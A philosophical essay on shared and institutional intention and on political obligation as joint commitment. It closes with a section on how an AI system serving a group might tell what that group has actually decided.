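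Bratman's other objection concerns officials who don't care about the institution they serve. Suppose a judge intends only to do what she must to get paid. Ludwig thinks that members of an institution accept its rules, and that this involves intending that people follow them. The judge has no such intention, so on his view she isn't a member of the state, and her rulings aren't part of what we mean by the state's actions. Ludwig replies that government officials have accepted their roles. That seems true if accepting a role means recognising how it works, but his account needs the stronger kind of acceptance, and the judge could do her job for decades without it.

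### Painting a house for the money

The example of the judge comes from the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, who thinks that people like her are normal in large organisations. In his main example, which is smaller, Abel wants his house painted, so he offers Baker 1,000 dollars to follow his instructions and makes Charlie the same offer. He tells Baker to scrape off the old paint and Charlie to put a new coat on the bare wood. Baker scrapes the front of the house, then moves to the back while Charlie paints the front. Shapiro thinks that they intentionally paint the house together.

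Suppose Charlie announces halfway through that he is quitting. Baker says he doesn't mind, because he will get his money anyway. If Baker had intended that *they* paint the house, he would have been irrational not to pick up a brush, tell Abel, or try to persuade Charlie to stay. He does none of these things, and he hasn't changed his mind about the job, so Shapiro infers that he never had that intention. But if Charlie decides to stay and finishes the job, they will still have painted the house together.

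Being paid doesn't always alienate people from a project. If Abel had promised to pay only for a finished house, Baker and Charlie would both have had to intend that they finish it, even if they hated him. They are alienated because Abel, like most employers, pays each of them just for doing his own part. In Shapiro's larger example, Dilbert programs for Microsoft and gets his salary whether or not the new operating system succeeds.

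The painters are also a problem for Gilbert's account, since neither has committed himself to painting the house with the other as a body. They even seem to be a counterexample to the account of the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who requires only that each participant intend to contribute to the joint activity. Baker knows that his scraping contributes to painting the house, but he intends only to follow Abel's instructions.

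Bratman can partly defend himself, because he now claims only that his conditions are sufficient for shared intention. The painters would then show that people can act together in another way, which is compatible with his account of couples who cook dinner. Someone could also deny that Baker and Charlie paint the house together in any interesting sense, and say that Abel gets two people to paint it. But a firm may consist largely of people like Baker, and on this view they would do very little together.

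Shapiro's other argument would apply even if every employee were enthusiastic. In a small group, I can intend that we do something because our intentions depend on each other. In a firm of 10,000, most employees have never met one another. A driver can't base her intention on a clerk's if she doesn't know he exists, and the firm will still replace its vans if she resigns.

Bratman could let an employee intend that *the employees, whoever they are*, make the switch, even if she can't name all her colleagues, since he allows "we" to pick out a loosely defined group. But her intention still wouldn't settle whether the switch happens, so she would have a hope or a goal for the firm, not an intention in Bratman's sense.

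### Shared plans

Shapiro keeps Bratman's idea that we should look for whatever coordinates people's actions and plans, but denies that it has to be a shared intention. Abel's intention that the others paint his house, together with each man's intention to do as Abel says, is enough to coordinate them. On Shapiro's own account, members of a group act together intentionally when:

- There is a shared plan for them to do something.
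- Each intentionally follows his or her part of it.
- They resolve conflicts about it peacefully and openly.
- All of this is common knowledge.
- The activity happens because of the plan and because they follow it.

People share a plan if they accept it and somebody designed it, at least in part, so that they could act together. Dancers in a chorus line who take off their hats share a plan, but men who take off their hats in church normally don't, even though they all do the same thing. To accept a plan, people must each be committed to doing their own part and to letting the others do theirs. They don't have to know all the details, as long as they could find out about the parts that affect them and the people they are likely to deal with.

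Any large group will include some people who are lazy, rebellious or corrupt, so Shapiro requires only that *most* participants accept the plan. Those who don't accept it don't count as having acted together with the rest. He also drops the idea that everyone in a large project works together. Masons laid the foundations of the cathedral of Saint John the Divine in New York at the end of the nineteenth century, and others were still laying bricks there when Shapiro was writing. They all participated in building it, although the first and last masons could never have met.

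Shapiro even thinks that people can act together when nobody intends the result. In his example, a parent asks two children to pick up their toys and hopes, but doesn't intend, that they will. Each child does it to please the parent, and hopes the other won't, in order to look better by comparison. Shapiro thinks they have cleaned the room together, though neither child wanted it clean. On his account, then, we can't infer that people want a result from the fact that they acted together to produce it.

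### Authority as a way of making plans fit

A firm also has to deal with events that its plans don't cover, which is partly why Shapiro thinks authority is useful. Suppose some friends sailed from New York to Nova Scotia. They couldn't coordinate in storms, and they wasted time deciding whether to stop in Maine because nobody had a strong preference. For their next trip, they appoint a captain. She is as committed as the crew to making everyone's plans mesh, because the boat will be in trouble if she plans to dock in Maine and they plan to dock in Nova Scotia. She can adjust, persuade or bargain, as Bratman's cooks have to, but she can also give orders.

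In the simplest case, the captain has authority over a sailor on the trip if she intends him to adopt her orders as part of his own plans and adjust his other plans to fit, he intends to do so, and both intentions are common knowledge between them. If he then disobeys without a good reason to reconsider, he is irrational, because he is acting against his own intention. But this kind of authority, which a leader of bank robbers can also have, does not imply that he is obligated to obey or that he was wise to submit to her.

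This simple kind of authority wouldn't be enough for a firm. A boss would have no authority over an employee who never intended to listen to him, and everybody would have to agree on a new manager whenever the old one left. Shapiro solves this by including the authority in the shared plan. The friends could agree that the captain will be whoever has the most experience, and that a former captain's orders stand until somebody cancels them. If most participants accept such a plan, a person can have authority without intending to have it, or be subject to it without accepting it.

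The plan can also specify which acts count as decisions. If a bank manager stamps "Approved" on a loan application, the loan is approved whatever she was thinking, so the cashier doesn't have to guess what she meant. Such a rule is even more useful when a legislature decides, since its members may have had different aims, and some may have voted for a bill hoping it would fail.

Shapiro admits that his model covers only authority over people who take part in the activity. Judges and legislators may make and apply the law together, but ordinary citizens have to obey it without taking part. He suggests that the officials' shared plans might also create authority over citizens, but he doesn't try to show that they do.

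### Bratman on institutions

Bratman has since developed his own theory of organisations in *Shared and Institutional Agency*. Roth (2023), in a review of the book, explains that Bratman sees an organisation as made up of smaller groups, rather than as one very large group of people acting together. On this view, the members of each smaller group may share intentions, and rules connect the groups and settle conflicts between them.

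Bratman takes his idea of a rule from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. People have a social rule when they regularly behave in a certain way and treat this behaviour as a standard for criticising themselves and others. On Bratman's account, they treat it as a standard because they share a policy of following it, though not everyone has to share the policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his distinction between a rule's kernel, the people who intend that others follow it too, and its penumbra, the people who comply because of what the kernel does. If the delivery firm's managers want everyone to submit expenses through the finance department, they are the kernel of that rule, and a driver who fills in the form only to get her money back is in the penumbra.

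Some of an institution's rules specify who has authority to make decisions and how to make them. Bratman argues that these procedures can produce an intention of the institution itself. Suppose a company decides, by its usual procedures, to send medical supplies to another country. If the decision leads its staff to arrange transport and rule out conflicting plans, it plays the same role as an individual's intention. Bratman concludes that the company intends to send the supplies.

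In *Bratman on institutional agency*, Brown (2025) lists Bratman's further conditions. The decision must be consistent with the institution's other decisions, unless an authorised rule settles the conflict. It must also tend to shape what people in the institution later think and do, and they must not disagree too much about the relevant facts and means.

The company can intend to send the supplies without having a reason for it. One employee may support sending them to reduce suffering, another to keep a promise to donors, and another because the law requires it, and the company need not choose between these reasons. Ludwig thinks a committee's mind can be "quite empty except for a handful of thoughts", and concludes that it isn't really an agent. List and Pettit agree that an agent needs a rich set of attitudes, but think some groups have one. Bratman suggests instead that an institution's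 intentions differ in kind from a person's and need fewer other attitudes around them.

Roth asks why Bratman's theory still needs shared intentions. If Bratman can explain why people in the penumbra comply without appealing to a shared intention, perhaps he could explain the kernel in the same way. It is also unclear how the theory connects successive generations of staff. Bratman's shared intentions belong to particular people, so managers who arrive after the founders have left can't share the founders' intention. They may have similar policies, but they would be coping with the founders' rules rather than continuing a joint activity with the founders. Roth allows that this may be a realistic picture of how institutions last.

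### What counts as a firm's evidence and reasons

Brown's objections concern belief more than intention. Bratman says that what an institution accepts is a belief only if it is closely tied to the evidence, but he doesn't say what an institution's evidence is. It can't simply be the information that goes into the institution's procedures, because an oil company might exclude well-established facts about climate change and include fringe theories that suit its business.

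The institution's evidence also can't be all the evidence any of its members have. Suppose a man in a university department has harassed a colleague, and neither of them has told anybody else. The department has excellent procedures for dealing with complaints, but nobody has made one. Two of its members know what happened, yet Brown thinks the department has no evidence of it, and we wouldn't blame the department for failing to act.

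Brown also thinks Bratman can't explain an institution's reasons. Suppose two companies adopt the same green policy, and neither states a reason. One has always put profit first, while the other has often accepted lower returns to protect the environment. Only the second seems to deserve praise, so the companies must have different reasons even though their procedures produced the same decision. Even if a company states a reason, it might not be the real one. An oil company could resolve to reduce its activity in a river delta "to safeguard birdlife" when it really wants to attract green investors. It might even make sure the birds benefit, because the investors will check.

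We can't find a group's reason by counting its members' reasons. Brown borrows an example from Jennifer Lackey in which 60 museum guards all believe, with good evidence, that one of the guards is planning a theft. Twenty suspect Albert, twenty suspect Bernard and twenty suspect Cecil. The group seems justified in believing that one of the guards is planning a theft, even though no single reason for believing it is common to most of them.

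Bratman could answer part of this by looking at more than one decision. If the oil company would have dropped its policy as soon as green investors lost interest, that is good evidence that it wasn't protecting the delta for the sake of the birds. Its earlier decisions might show what it would have done, as they do for Brown's two companies. This wouldn't settle what counts as an institution's evidence, and nobody could discover the company's reason just by reading the resolution. Brown recommends attributing plans directly to institutions, without building them out of members' intentions. That would avoid the difficulties of Bratman's construction, but we would still need a way to tell which reason an institution acted on.

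### When managers ignore the board

Suppose the delivery firm's directors vote to replace the diesel vans and record the decision in the minutes, but the purchasing managers think the decision is foolish and keep ordering diesel vans. The table applies each account to the directors' decision, using Tuomela's and Gilbert's accounts of company belief as models for company intention.

| Account | Does the firm intend to switch? | What the account keeps | What it gives up |
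| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuomela | Yes, if the managers ought to accept the decision | A clear answer about whose decisions count | The need for other members actually to agree |
| Gilbert, with a convention | Yes, while the directors remain jointly committed | Obligations between the directors | Readiness expressed by everyone in the firm |
| Ludwig | Strictly, only individuals intend things | A world without group minds | The place of managers without shares among the firm's agents |
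| Shapiro | The staff don't yet share a plan to switch if most of those it is for reject it | Joint action by people who don't care about the result | Any inference from taking part to wanting the outcome |
| Bratman's later account | Probably not, because the decision isn't guiding what people do | The link between intending and later planning | Shared intention across the whole firm |

A van manufacturer that wants to know how many electric vans the firm will order should prefer Bratman's answer, while a shareholder who wants to know whether the managers are defying the firm should prefer Tuomela's, since managers can defy the firm only if it has made an official decision. The two accounts work well together because Tuomela's identifies whose decisions to look for and Bratman's helps establish whether those who must carry out a decision have adopted it. If the managers give in and start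 ordering electric vans, both accounts imply that the firm intends to switch. List and Pettit would also ask whether the firm keeps this decision consistent with its others, such as how much it has agreed to spend.

Bratman's original conditions can still apply to small groups inside the firm. The nine directors may each intend that they run it together by way of meshing subplans, and six mechanics in the same depot may each intend that they repair vans together in the same way. Gilbert's directed obligations are also most plausible in groups of this size, where people know who is relying on them.

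The other employees may accept a part in the plan simply by driving whichever van is in the yard. Suppose a survey of all 10,000 found that 7,000 would rather keep the diesel vans. If the directors stood by their decision and the staff carried it out, the firm would still intend to switch, according to Tuomela's account, Gilbert's extended account and Bratman's later one.

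## Political obligation and membership in a nation

Most citizens can't leave their country as easily as an employee can leave a firm, and few applied to join it. Yet many think they owe its institutions a kind of support that they don't owe to those of an equally decent country next door. In *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006), Margaret Gilbert explains this by treating a political society as a plural subject.

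Gilbert asks whether membership in a political society is enough, by itself, to obligate someone to uphold its institutions, regardless of whether its laws are just or risky to break. Lefkowitz's review of her book, also titled *A Theory of Political Obligation*, explains that she is looking for a *genuine* obligation, which gives a person sufficient reason to act whatever her inclinations and self-interest, though another obligation may outweigh it. A legal obligation may not give such a reason. For example, a law can require people to inform on their neighbours without giving them any reason to do so except fear of punishment.

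### From membership to obligation

Smith (2007), in *A Theory of Political Obligation*, another review of the book, finds two premises in the argument, from which the conclusion follows:

1. The members of a political society are jointly committed to upholding its political institutions.
2. People who are jointly committed to something are obligated to one another to do their parts in it.
3. So the members of a political society are obligated to one another to uphold its political institutions.

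The first premise depends on Gilbert's definition of a society as a group whose members have jointly committed to accept, as a body, a rule that they are to do certain things in certain circumstances. The society is political if its rules settle matters that people have to settle to live together peacefully. The rule might be to do whatever Rex decides, or to obey whoever meets some condition, such as being the king's daughter or having won the last election.

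Since this premise follows from definitions, finding a citizen with no commitment can't refute it. Gilbert would say such a person lives in the society without being a member of it. Smith compares this to a swallowed coin, which is inside you but isn't part of you the way your liver is. But the definitions don't establish how many members a society has. A country that has issued ten million passports might have ten million members in Gilbert's sense, a few thousand, or none.

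The second premise applies Gilbert's account of José and Marta's walk to citizens. It implies that citizens owe their support to each other, not to the state. *Mind the Economy/Justice 163*, in Il Sole 24 Ore, points out that on this view a tax evader wrongs his fellow citizens and not just the treasury.

Some everyday reactions seem to fit Gilbert's view. If a Dane boasts about dodging Danish taxes, another Dane can tell him off, but a Peruvian tourist who did the same might be told it is none of her business. Fairness would also explain this, since the other Dane pays more because of him and the tourist doesn't. *Political Obligation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a fairness principle from H. L. A. Hart, that people who restrict their own liberty in a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Better evidence for Gilbert would be a case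 where fellow citizens have a special standing to complain even though the offence leaves them no worse off.

### A contract that almost nobody made

Social contract theorists hold that laws bind citizens because the citizens agreed to them. This would explain why people have obligations to their own country in particular, and why obeying the law can be a form of self-government. The obvious objection is that almost nobody has made such an agreement. Locke and Rousseau thought that people consent tacitly by living in a country, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains why most philosophers reject this. Most residents don't know they are supposed to be consenting, and many couldn't afford to leave. David Hume made the second point in 1748, using the example of a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. Voting looks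 more like consent, but every democracy has citizens who don't vote.

Gilbert accepts that most citizens never agreed to anything, but she doesn't think a joint commitment needs an agreement. Citizens can express their readiness to be committed over many years by saying "our laws", or by not objecting when others say it. In Smith's example, a person's spouse says "We're leaving" in an aggressive tone, and the person silently accepts it. The two are then jointly committed to leaving, though it would be odd to say they had agreed to leave.

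Smith also notices a less obvious difference between Gilbert's account and the social contract. In the traditional picture, each citizen puts himself in debt to the others by his own consent or promise. In Gilbert's, all the citizens together create each citizen's debt, so they take a claim on his future actions rather than receive it from him. He is one of the people who take it, because there is no joint commitment until he has expressed his readiness too. However, it may be harder to persuade him that he owes something when he can't point to any act by which he gave it away.

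The other standard objection, from Simmons, is that an agreement can't bind citizens whose only other option was to emigrate. Gilbert gives the same reply as she does about Ben's agreement at gunpoint. If outright threats don't prevent people from committing themselves, the hardship of emigrating doesn't either. She writes in her 2006 book that people may have deliberated about their political obligations and yet "had little choice but to incur them".

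Gilbert extends her account of political obligation even to coerced pledges. Suppose a conqueror spares his captives on condition that they pledge allegiance to him. She thinks that a genuine pledge would affect what they have reason to do, even if the conqueror has no moral right to their obedience. This also explains why he would demand a pledge when he already has soldiers, since people who think they have bound themselves may obey when no soldier is watching.

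### How strangers could commit themselves together

Most citizens of a modern state will never meet, and they don't know of each other's existence as individuals. Gilbert thinks they can still be parties to one joint commitment if four conditions hold:

1. They all have the same conception of the population, such as "people living on this island" or "Americans".
2. Each is ready to enter the commitment with all the others.
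3. Each has expressed this readiness to the others *as* islanders or Americans.
4. All of this is common knowledge in the population.

It is therefore enough for an islander to know that people who live on the island are ready to uphold its council, and that they know the same about her. She doesn't have to know that a particular fisherman on the far shore is ready to. Gilbert says that whether a real population meets the conditions is an empirical question.

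In a very large population, it might be common knowledge only that *most* people have expressed readiness. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Gilbert allows that the plural subject may then have blurred boundaries. This is realistic, but it creates a problem for the obligations. Suppose 80 per cent of the islanders have expressed readiness and nobody can tell which ones. If one islander rebukes another at random for ignoring the council, the chance that both are parties to the commitment is about 64 per cent. In more than a third of such rebukes, the person making the rebuke would lack the standing to do so or the person receiving it would owe nothing. The commitment would also bind only some unknown part of the islanders, rather than "the islanders" as a whole.

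### Going along with the government

Simmons's objections to Gilbert concern what ordinary citizens do and feel. One is that Gilbert mistakes acquiescence for an act that could create an obligation. In *Political Obligation and Authority*, Simmons notes that people often obey and support governments out of fear of punishment, habit, or attachments that have little to do with reasons. A shopkeeper, for example, may pay her taxes on time to avoid a fine.

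The political philosopher John Horton replies that Simmons assumes what he has to prove. Horton's *In Defence of Associative Political Obligations* defends theories on which people have obligations just because they occupy a role, such as daughter or citizen, and he counts Gilbert's theory among them. He thinks silence can create obligations where people generally understand it as assent, as they might when a chairperson asks whether anyone objects.

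This shows that acquiescence can bind people, but Gilbert also requires each party to express readiness, so the others must be able to recognise the conduct as an expression of it. At a meeting, everybody knows that the chairperson has put a question and that silence counts as an answer. Nobody has put a question to the shopkeeper, and her neighbours cannot tell her tax payments from those of someone who pays only to avoid fines. Simmons's objection is therefore strong even by Gilbert's own standards.

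Talk of "our government" looks like better evidence, because people face no penalty for saying "the government" instead. Gilbert relies heavily on it. But speakers often use "our" only to identify which thing they mean. Tenants who have never met each other say "our landlord", and prisoners can complain about "our guards" without having committed themselves to anything. A sentence such as "We should never have gone to war" is more promising, especially from someone who opposed the war and had no part in it. She seems to accept the decision as in some way hers. Even so, she may be speaking as sports fans do when they say "We lost", and a fan can switch teams without the other fans' agreement.

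A related difficulty is that people may not direct their readiness at each other. Simmons argues that even in democracies, citizens commonly see public services as something they buy from a central authority with their taxes. He uses this against Hart's principle, but it also counts against Gilbert. Someone who thinks of herself as the state's customer might be ready to keep paying as long as the service is good, but she has offered nothing to the other customers.

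### Feeling bound and being bound

Simmons also accuses Gilbert of confusing felt obligations with real ones. People may feel they owe something to their government because schools and politicians have told them so since childhood. Horton agrees that people can be wrong about their obligations. For example, a woman may think she owes gratitude to one man when another helped her. But he says that the mere possibility of mass delusion proves little, and that a critic should have strong reasons for thinking so many reflective people are mistaken.

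This is a fair reply on behalf of Horton's project, which is to show that thinking in terms of such obligations is coherent and reasonable. Gilbert has the more ambitious aim of showing that the obligations are genuine. She can argue that joint commitment explains the feeling well, but taking part in flag ceremonies as a child might explain it equally well. To choose between these explanations, we need to know whether the joint commitment exists, and the feeling alone can't establish that.

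Simmons's third objection is that Gilbert confuses what people can reasonably expect with what they are entitled to. The housewives of Königsberg set their clocks by Immanuel Kant's daily walk, which he always took at the same time, but he had no obligation to them to keep doing so. Simmons thinks fellow citizens are in much the same position, since they have come to rely on each other's regular behaviour without having agreed on anything.

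Horton answers with a rule of English law. If a farmer lets people walk across his land for long enough, and they make plans on that basis, the public can acquire a right of way. So regular conduct sometimes creates obligations between strangers, and obeying the law might do so too. But this defence appeals to reliance, and Gilbert refuses to explain even José's obligation to Marta by reliance. If Horton is right, citizens may have obligations to each other whether or not they are jointly committed.

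### Owing support to an unjust state

Gilbert's account implies that the members of a cruel state owe it to each other to uphold its institutions, though she adds that morality may require them not to. Lefkowitz doubts that they have any real obligation for morality to outweigh. He discusses her example in which Jack surprises Carol while she is robbing his house, and she makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. When he calls them anyway, Carol can at least rebuke him by citing his promise. If another burglar, Fran, had robbed Jack without extracting a promise, it would be bizarre for her to complain that he had called the police.

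Lefkowitz agrees that the promise explains this difference, but he thinks it only makes Carol's complaint *intelligible* and gives Jack no reason to keep quiet. If the obligations Gilbert describes were genuine in her sense, Jack would be acting against reason if he called the police just because he wanted his property back. This is hard to believe, and so is the same claim about the conqueror's captives. A captive who has pledged to obey the curfew but slips out one night to play cards with a friend doesn't seem to have made a mistake in reasoning.

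Lefkowitz also finds it odd to speak of genuine reasons that moral reasons always override. This objection seems weaker for a whole state than for a single promise. Even a very unjust government runs sewers and sets speed limits, and upholding those rules isn't immoral. A joint commitment to support the government's institutions could therefore affect what its members ought to do on an ordinary day.

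Seumas Miller, in his review of Gilbert's essays, objects that support for a totalitarian government should create no commitments at all, because such support is repugnant from the start. This is attractive as a moral verdict, but it leaves out behavior that an outsider might want to predict. The officials of such a government may hold each other to their shared cause and treat a colleague who defects as a traitor, not just as an opponent. Gilbert can explain why they think he has betrayed them, even if nobody else should hold his defection against him.

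Other theorists avoid the problem by restricting membership. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that people have obligations as members only if they could have left that role if they had wanted to. Oppressed people who can't leave it without undue hardship would then have no such obligations. Gilbert can't adopt this condition without giving up her view of coercion. She can only reply that many oppressed people have never expressed readiness for joint commitment, which may well be true.

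### Dissidents, immigrants, captives and secessionists

Since a passport doesn't make someone a member in Gilbert's sense, her account gives unexpected results for people whose membership is in doubt.

Suppose two dissidents refuse to pay a tax that funds an unjust war. One carries a banner reading "This is our country too". She can accept that she owes her fellow citizens support for their institutions and argue that a higher principle outweighs this obligation. The other refused to pledge allegiance at school, has never voted, and always speaks of "the people who run this place". On Gilbert's account, he is only a resident, so he breaks the law without violating any joint commitment. If he had once been a member, he would still be bound unless the country's rules allowed him to renounce his membership, because in general no one can leave a joint commitment on their own.

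Recent immigrants who have sworn an oath of citizenship are among the clearest examples of members of a nation. They have publicly expressed to their new compatriots a commitment that most native citizens have never had to state. Some came because life at home had become intolerable, but on Gilbert's view this pressure doesn't undo the oath. An immigrant with no passport who has spent ten years talking about "our town" at residents' meetings may also be a member, though perhaps only of the town. A tourist isn't a member, so any duty she has to obey the law must come from something other than membership.

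Members of a conquered minority who sincerely pledged allegiance have expressed a readiness to commit themselves, while those who obey the same decrees only from fear have not. But a pledge to a conqueror is an exchange with him, so it doesn't follow that those who made it have committed themselves together with his existing subjects, or with each other. Their grandchildren have made no pledge, and may have grown up saying "we" about the empire, about their own people, or about both.

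Whether a province needs permission to secede can depend on its history. Suppose nine out of ten people in a province vote to leave the country. If they are parties to a joint commitment with the rest of the country, the vote alone doesn't release them, unless the country's rules provide for secession. If they never joined such a commitment, they don't need permission. The vote shows what they want now but not whether they joined, and the two sides are likely to disagree about that.

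The philosopher Harry Beran would avoid such disputes by having states openly ask people to accept an obligation to obey the law. Those who refused could leave, secede with like-minded people, or live in a territory reserved for dissenters. People's responses would give an observer far better evidence than is available now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether such a choice would be truly voluntary, but that matters less on Gilbert's account than on Beran's.

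### National values and national guilt

"Nation" sometimes means a country or state. In another sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to distinguish nationalism from patriotism, a nation is a people with a common ancestry, history and culture. A nation in this sense is not the same as a political society, since it may be spread over several states, and one state may contain several nations.

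Nobody expresses readiness for anything by having certain ancestors or growing up with a certain language. So a nation in the cultural sense isn't automatically a plural subject, and many statements about nations may be true only as summaries of facts about their members. "The Welsh love singing" probably means that many Welsh people do. Some nations could also be plural subjects, for example if their members have for generations openly supported one another in keeping a banned language alive. But they would then be jointly committed to preserving the language, not necessarily to upholding a government.

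On Gilbert's approach, the members of a nation share a value only if they are jointly committed to upholding it as a body. Agreement in a survey is not enough. If a country were committed to monarchy in this way, any citizen would be entitled to rebuke a republican compatriot who told a foreigner "Monarchy is absurd" without adding "personally". Some people do react like this to compatriots who criticise their country abroad. Many others would say that in a free country he need not add "personally". Their view suggests either that there is no such joint commitment, or that it includes an understanding that members may speak freely.

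Patriotism does not require affection for one's country or agreement about values. In *Pro Patria*, Gilbert (2009) argues that someone acts patriotically if she acts on behalf of her country as such, and that she need not love it or think it has special virtues. A reservist who considers her country mediocre but reports for duty because it is hers would be acting patriotically. Gilbert explains this motive by what it means to be a member of a political society, so even members who dislike the government can have it.

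Gilbert treats guilt in a similar way. If a country has committed a massacre, it doesn't follow that any particular citizen is to blame. She thinks a blameless citizen can still sensibly feel guilt over being one of "us", and that the members can jointly commit to feeling remorse as a body. If their constitution lets a president speak for them on such matters, the president's apology might commit them all, even if most feel no remorse. A people without a state may have nobody who can apologise on its behalf. Victims who receive the president's apology have grounds to demand that the country act on it, for example by paying compensation, but they would be unwise to infer from it how individual citizens will treat them.

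### Does any country meet the conditions?

Anyone checking whether a real country meets Gilbert's four conditions would have to rule out other explanations of the same behaviour. The table lists some evidence to look for.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Another possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People have the same conception of the population | They agree on who counts as one of "us" | They are repeating the official definition |
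| Each is ready to be committed with the rest | They follow the rules when nobody could catch them | Habit, or a belief that the rules are good ones |
| Each has expressed this to the others | They take an oath, or say "we" about decisions they opposed | Somebody required the oath, or they talk as sports fans do |
| All of this is common knowledge | They expect strangers to accept a rebuke from a fellow citizen | They expect anyone to see that the conduct is unfair |

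A survey could separate joint commitment from fairness by varying who makes the complaint. Participants might read about a man who ignores a harmless but official ban on flying kites. A fellow citizen, a long-term foreign resident or a tourist then tells him off. If participants thought the fellow citizen had more standing to rebuke him than the foreign resident did, although the kite harmed neither of them, that would be some evidence for Gilbert. The existing experiments aren't encouraging, since people who don't think walking companions need permission to part are unlikely to think that compatriots who have never met are more tightly bound.

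The first condition probably holds, roughly, in many countries. The other three are doubtful for a whole citizenry, since every large country contains people who openly reject the state, people who obey it from fear and people who never think about it. It would also have to be common knowledge that other citizens are *ready to be committed*, but citizens can mostly observe only that others comply. The conditions are much easier to meet in a small self-governing community, where people speak up at meetings and notice who stays away. Within large countries, they may hold among legislators or activists who work together.

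Simmons (2019), in *Obligation, political*, describes sceptics who conclude that most citizens, even of decent states, have no political obligations. Many of these sceptics make an exception for the few who have explicitly committed themselves, for example by an oath of citizenship. Gilbert hopes to include almost everyone else by counting less explicit signs of readiness for joint commitment. But these signs have the most alternative explanations, so an observer who insisted on clear evidence would identify much the same few members as the sceptics.

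## What an AI system would need to detect to act on a group's will

An AI system that handles a group's money or answers its letters has to work out what the group wants. The evidence may be as ambiguous as the evidence about citizens. The table shows what each account would have the system look for. (Tuomela's operative members are those whose decisions count as the group's.)

| Account | Evidence for the attitude | What could be mistaken for it | Who can change it | What serving it means |
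| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List and Pettit | Rules for deciding, a record of decisions, and a history of acting on them consistently | The result of a poll | Whoever the rules empower | Carrying out decisions and pointing out conflicts between them |
| Gilbert | Words or conduct by which each party openly expressed readiness, and no later cancellation | Private agreement, politeness or habit | All the parties together, or whoever they agreed could decide | Helping the parties do what they owe each other |
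| Bratman | Each person's intention that the group act, plans adjusted to fit, and help for others | People merely keeping out of each other's way | Any participant, by giving up her own intention | Making people's plans fit, and telling them if someone drops out |
| Tuomela | Acceptance by the operative members, and members who follow the plan even when they disagree with it | Private support for the group's aims, or fear of its leaders | The operative members, under the group's rules | Helping members do their parts in the group's plan |

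Some of this evidence concerns what people would do if circumstances changed, so minutes and chat logs will rarely contain it. A record of smooth cooperation, for instance, may not show whether anyone would help a colleague who fell behind.

### One association, four answers

Suppose a gardening association with 30 members is considering whether to build a workshop. Its five committee members agree that it should do so if and only if members need a workshop, the association can afford one and there is a suitable site.

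| Committee member | Needed? | Affordable? | Suitable site? | Build it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| E | No | No | No | No |
| **Votes in favour** | **3 of 5** | **3 of 5** | **3 of 5** | **1 of 5** |

The committee uses the premise-based procedure, so it votes on the three reasons and records that the workshop will go ahead. But 18 of the 30 members oppose the workshop, and 12 never agreed that the committee could decide such things. An AI system that does the association's ordering has to decide whether to buy the timber.

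On List and Pettit's account, the association intends to build if it is organised enough to be an agent and this is its actual procedure. The 12 needn't have agreed to the committee's powers, as long as they knowingly go along with how the association runs. If the rules instead require the committee to vote on the project itself, the association has decided against it by 4 to 1. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so the system needs the rule book to determine what the association has decided.

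Tuomela would say that the association intends to build the workshop if the committee members have accepted this as its plan and the other members ought to go along. The second condition is doubtful because the 12 never accepted the committee. Tuomela takes a group's system of authority for granted, so his analysis can't settle whether the committee can decide for them.

On Gilbert's account, not all 30 are parties to the decision. The 18 who agreed to the committee's powers may have jointly committed themselves to accept what it decides. If so, they are committed to the workshop even if they dislike it. Between 6 and 18 of the opponents are among these 18, depending on how many are among the other 12. The system is not a party to the commitment, so it could remind these opponents of it but would have no standing to demand that they help.

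On Bratman's original account, the 30 members don't share an intention to build, because most of them don't intend that they build anything. The committee may not share one either, although its four opponents could form that intention in response to the vote. On his later account of institutions, the association could still intend to build if the decision started to guide what people did, for example, if the treasurer set money aside and turned down other uses of the site.

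Either buying the timber or cancelling the project could be a mistake, depending on which of these answers is right. Before doing either, the system could tell the committee that four of its five members oppose the workshop and ask the committee to confirm its decision. In the meantime, it could collect prices without committing anyone.

### Keeping track of commitments

Computer scientists have long tried to specify what teamwork requires of machines. In 1991, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed that a team member who privately concludes that the joint goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant must try to make this common knowledge in the team. She has to notify the others but does not have to ask their permission, so this requirement is closer to what survey participants say about walking companions than to Gilbert's concurrence condition.

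The SharedPlans model, which Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus published in its best-known form in 1996, is closer to Bratman's account. Team members can start with an incomplete plan, assign parts of it to individuals or subgroups, and intend that the others succeed in their parts. Both models specify attitudes for designers to build into cooperating machines, which is easier than finding out whether 30 people already have them.

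A recent logic deals more directly with who has committed to what. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026), in *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments*, represent each person's commitment as a point. A line connects two people who are jointly committed, and a filled triangle connects three. In their main example, Alex uses a group chat to invite Baldo and Carla to a party:

- If Baldo accepts and Carla refuses, all three are jointly committed, and Carla's part is to stay away. If she came after all, she couldn't expect there to be room for her.
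- If Baldo accepts and Carla doesn't reply, only Alex and Baldo are jointly committed. Carla has no commitment either way.
- If each pair agrees in private messages, there are three separate commitments, but the three friends have no commitment as a group.

Like Carla when she doesn't reply, the 12 members who never agreed to the committee's powers have given neither a yes nor a no, and a system that recorded everyone as one or the other would misdescribe them. Even if all 435 pairs of members had privately agreed to accept the committee's decisions, this wouldn't amount to a joint commitment of all 30. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) likewise separates a coalition's basic commitments from attitudes that analysts calculate from those of its members.

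The logic also covers changes by having people restate their commitments and dropping any they don't restate. If Baldo stops answering the chat, he disappears from the model, while Alex and Carla stay committed to each other. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana say that Baldo has violated his earlier commitment, but the updated model no longer contains it. On Gilbert's later view, he would usually still be bound until the others treated the commitment as over. A system that tracked commitments in Gilbert's sense would therefore have to keep the history as well as the current state.

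Cignarale and Rincon Galeana also assume that people keep their commitments, so a joint commitment is always fulfilled unless someone changes it. They leave unfaithful agents to future work, so the logic can't yet describe a commitment like Ned and Olive's, which neither means to keep. The logic could help a system keep consistent records, but someone would still have to judge whether "sounds good" in a group chat was a commitment.

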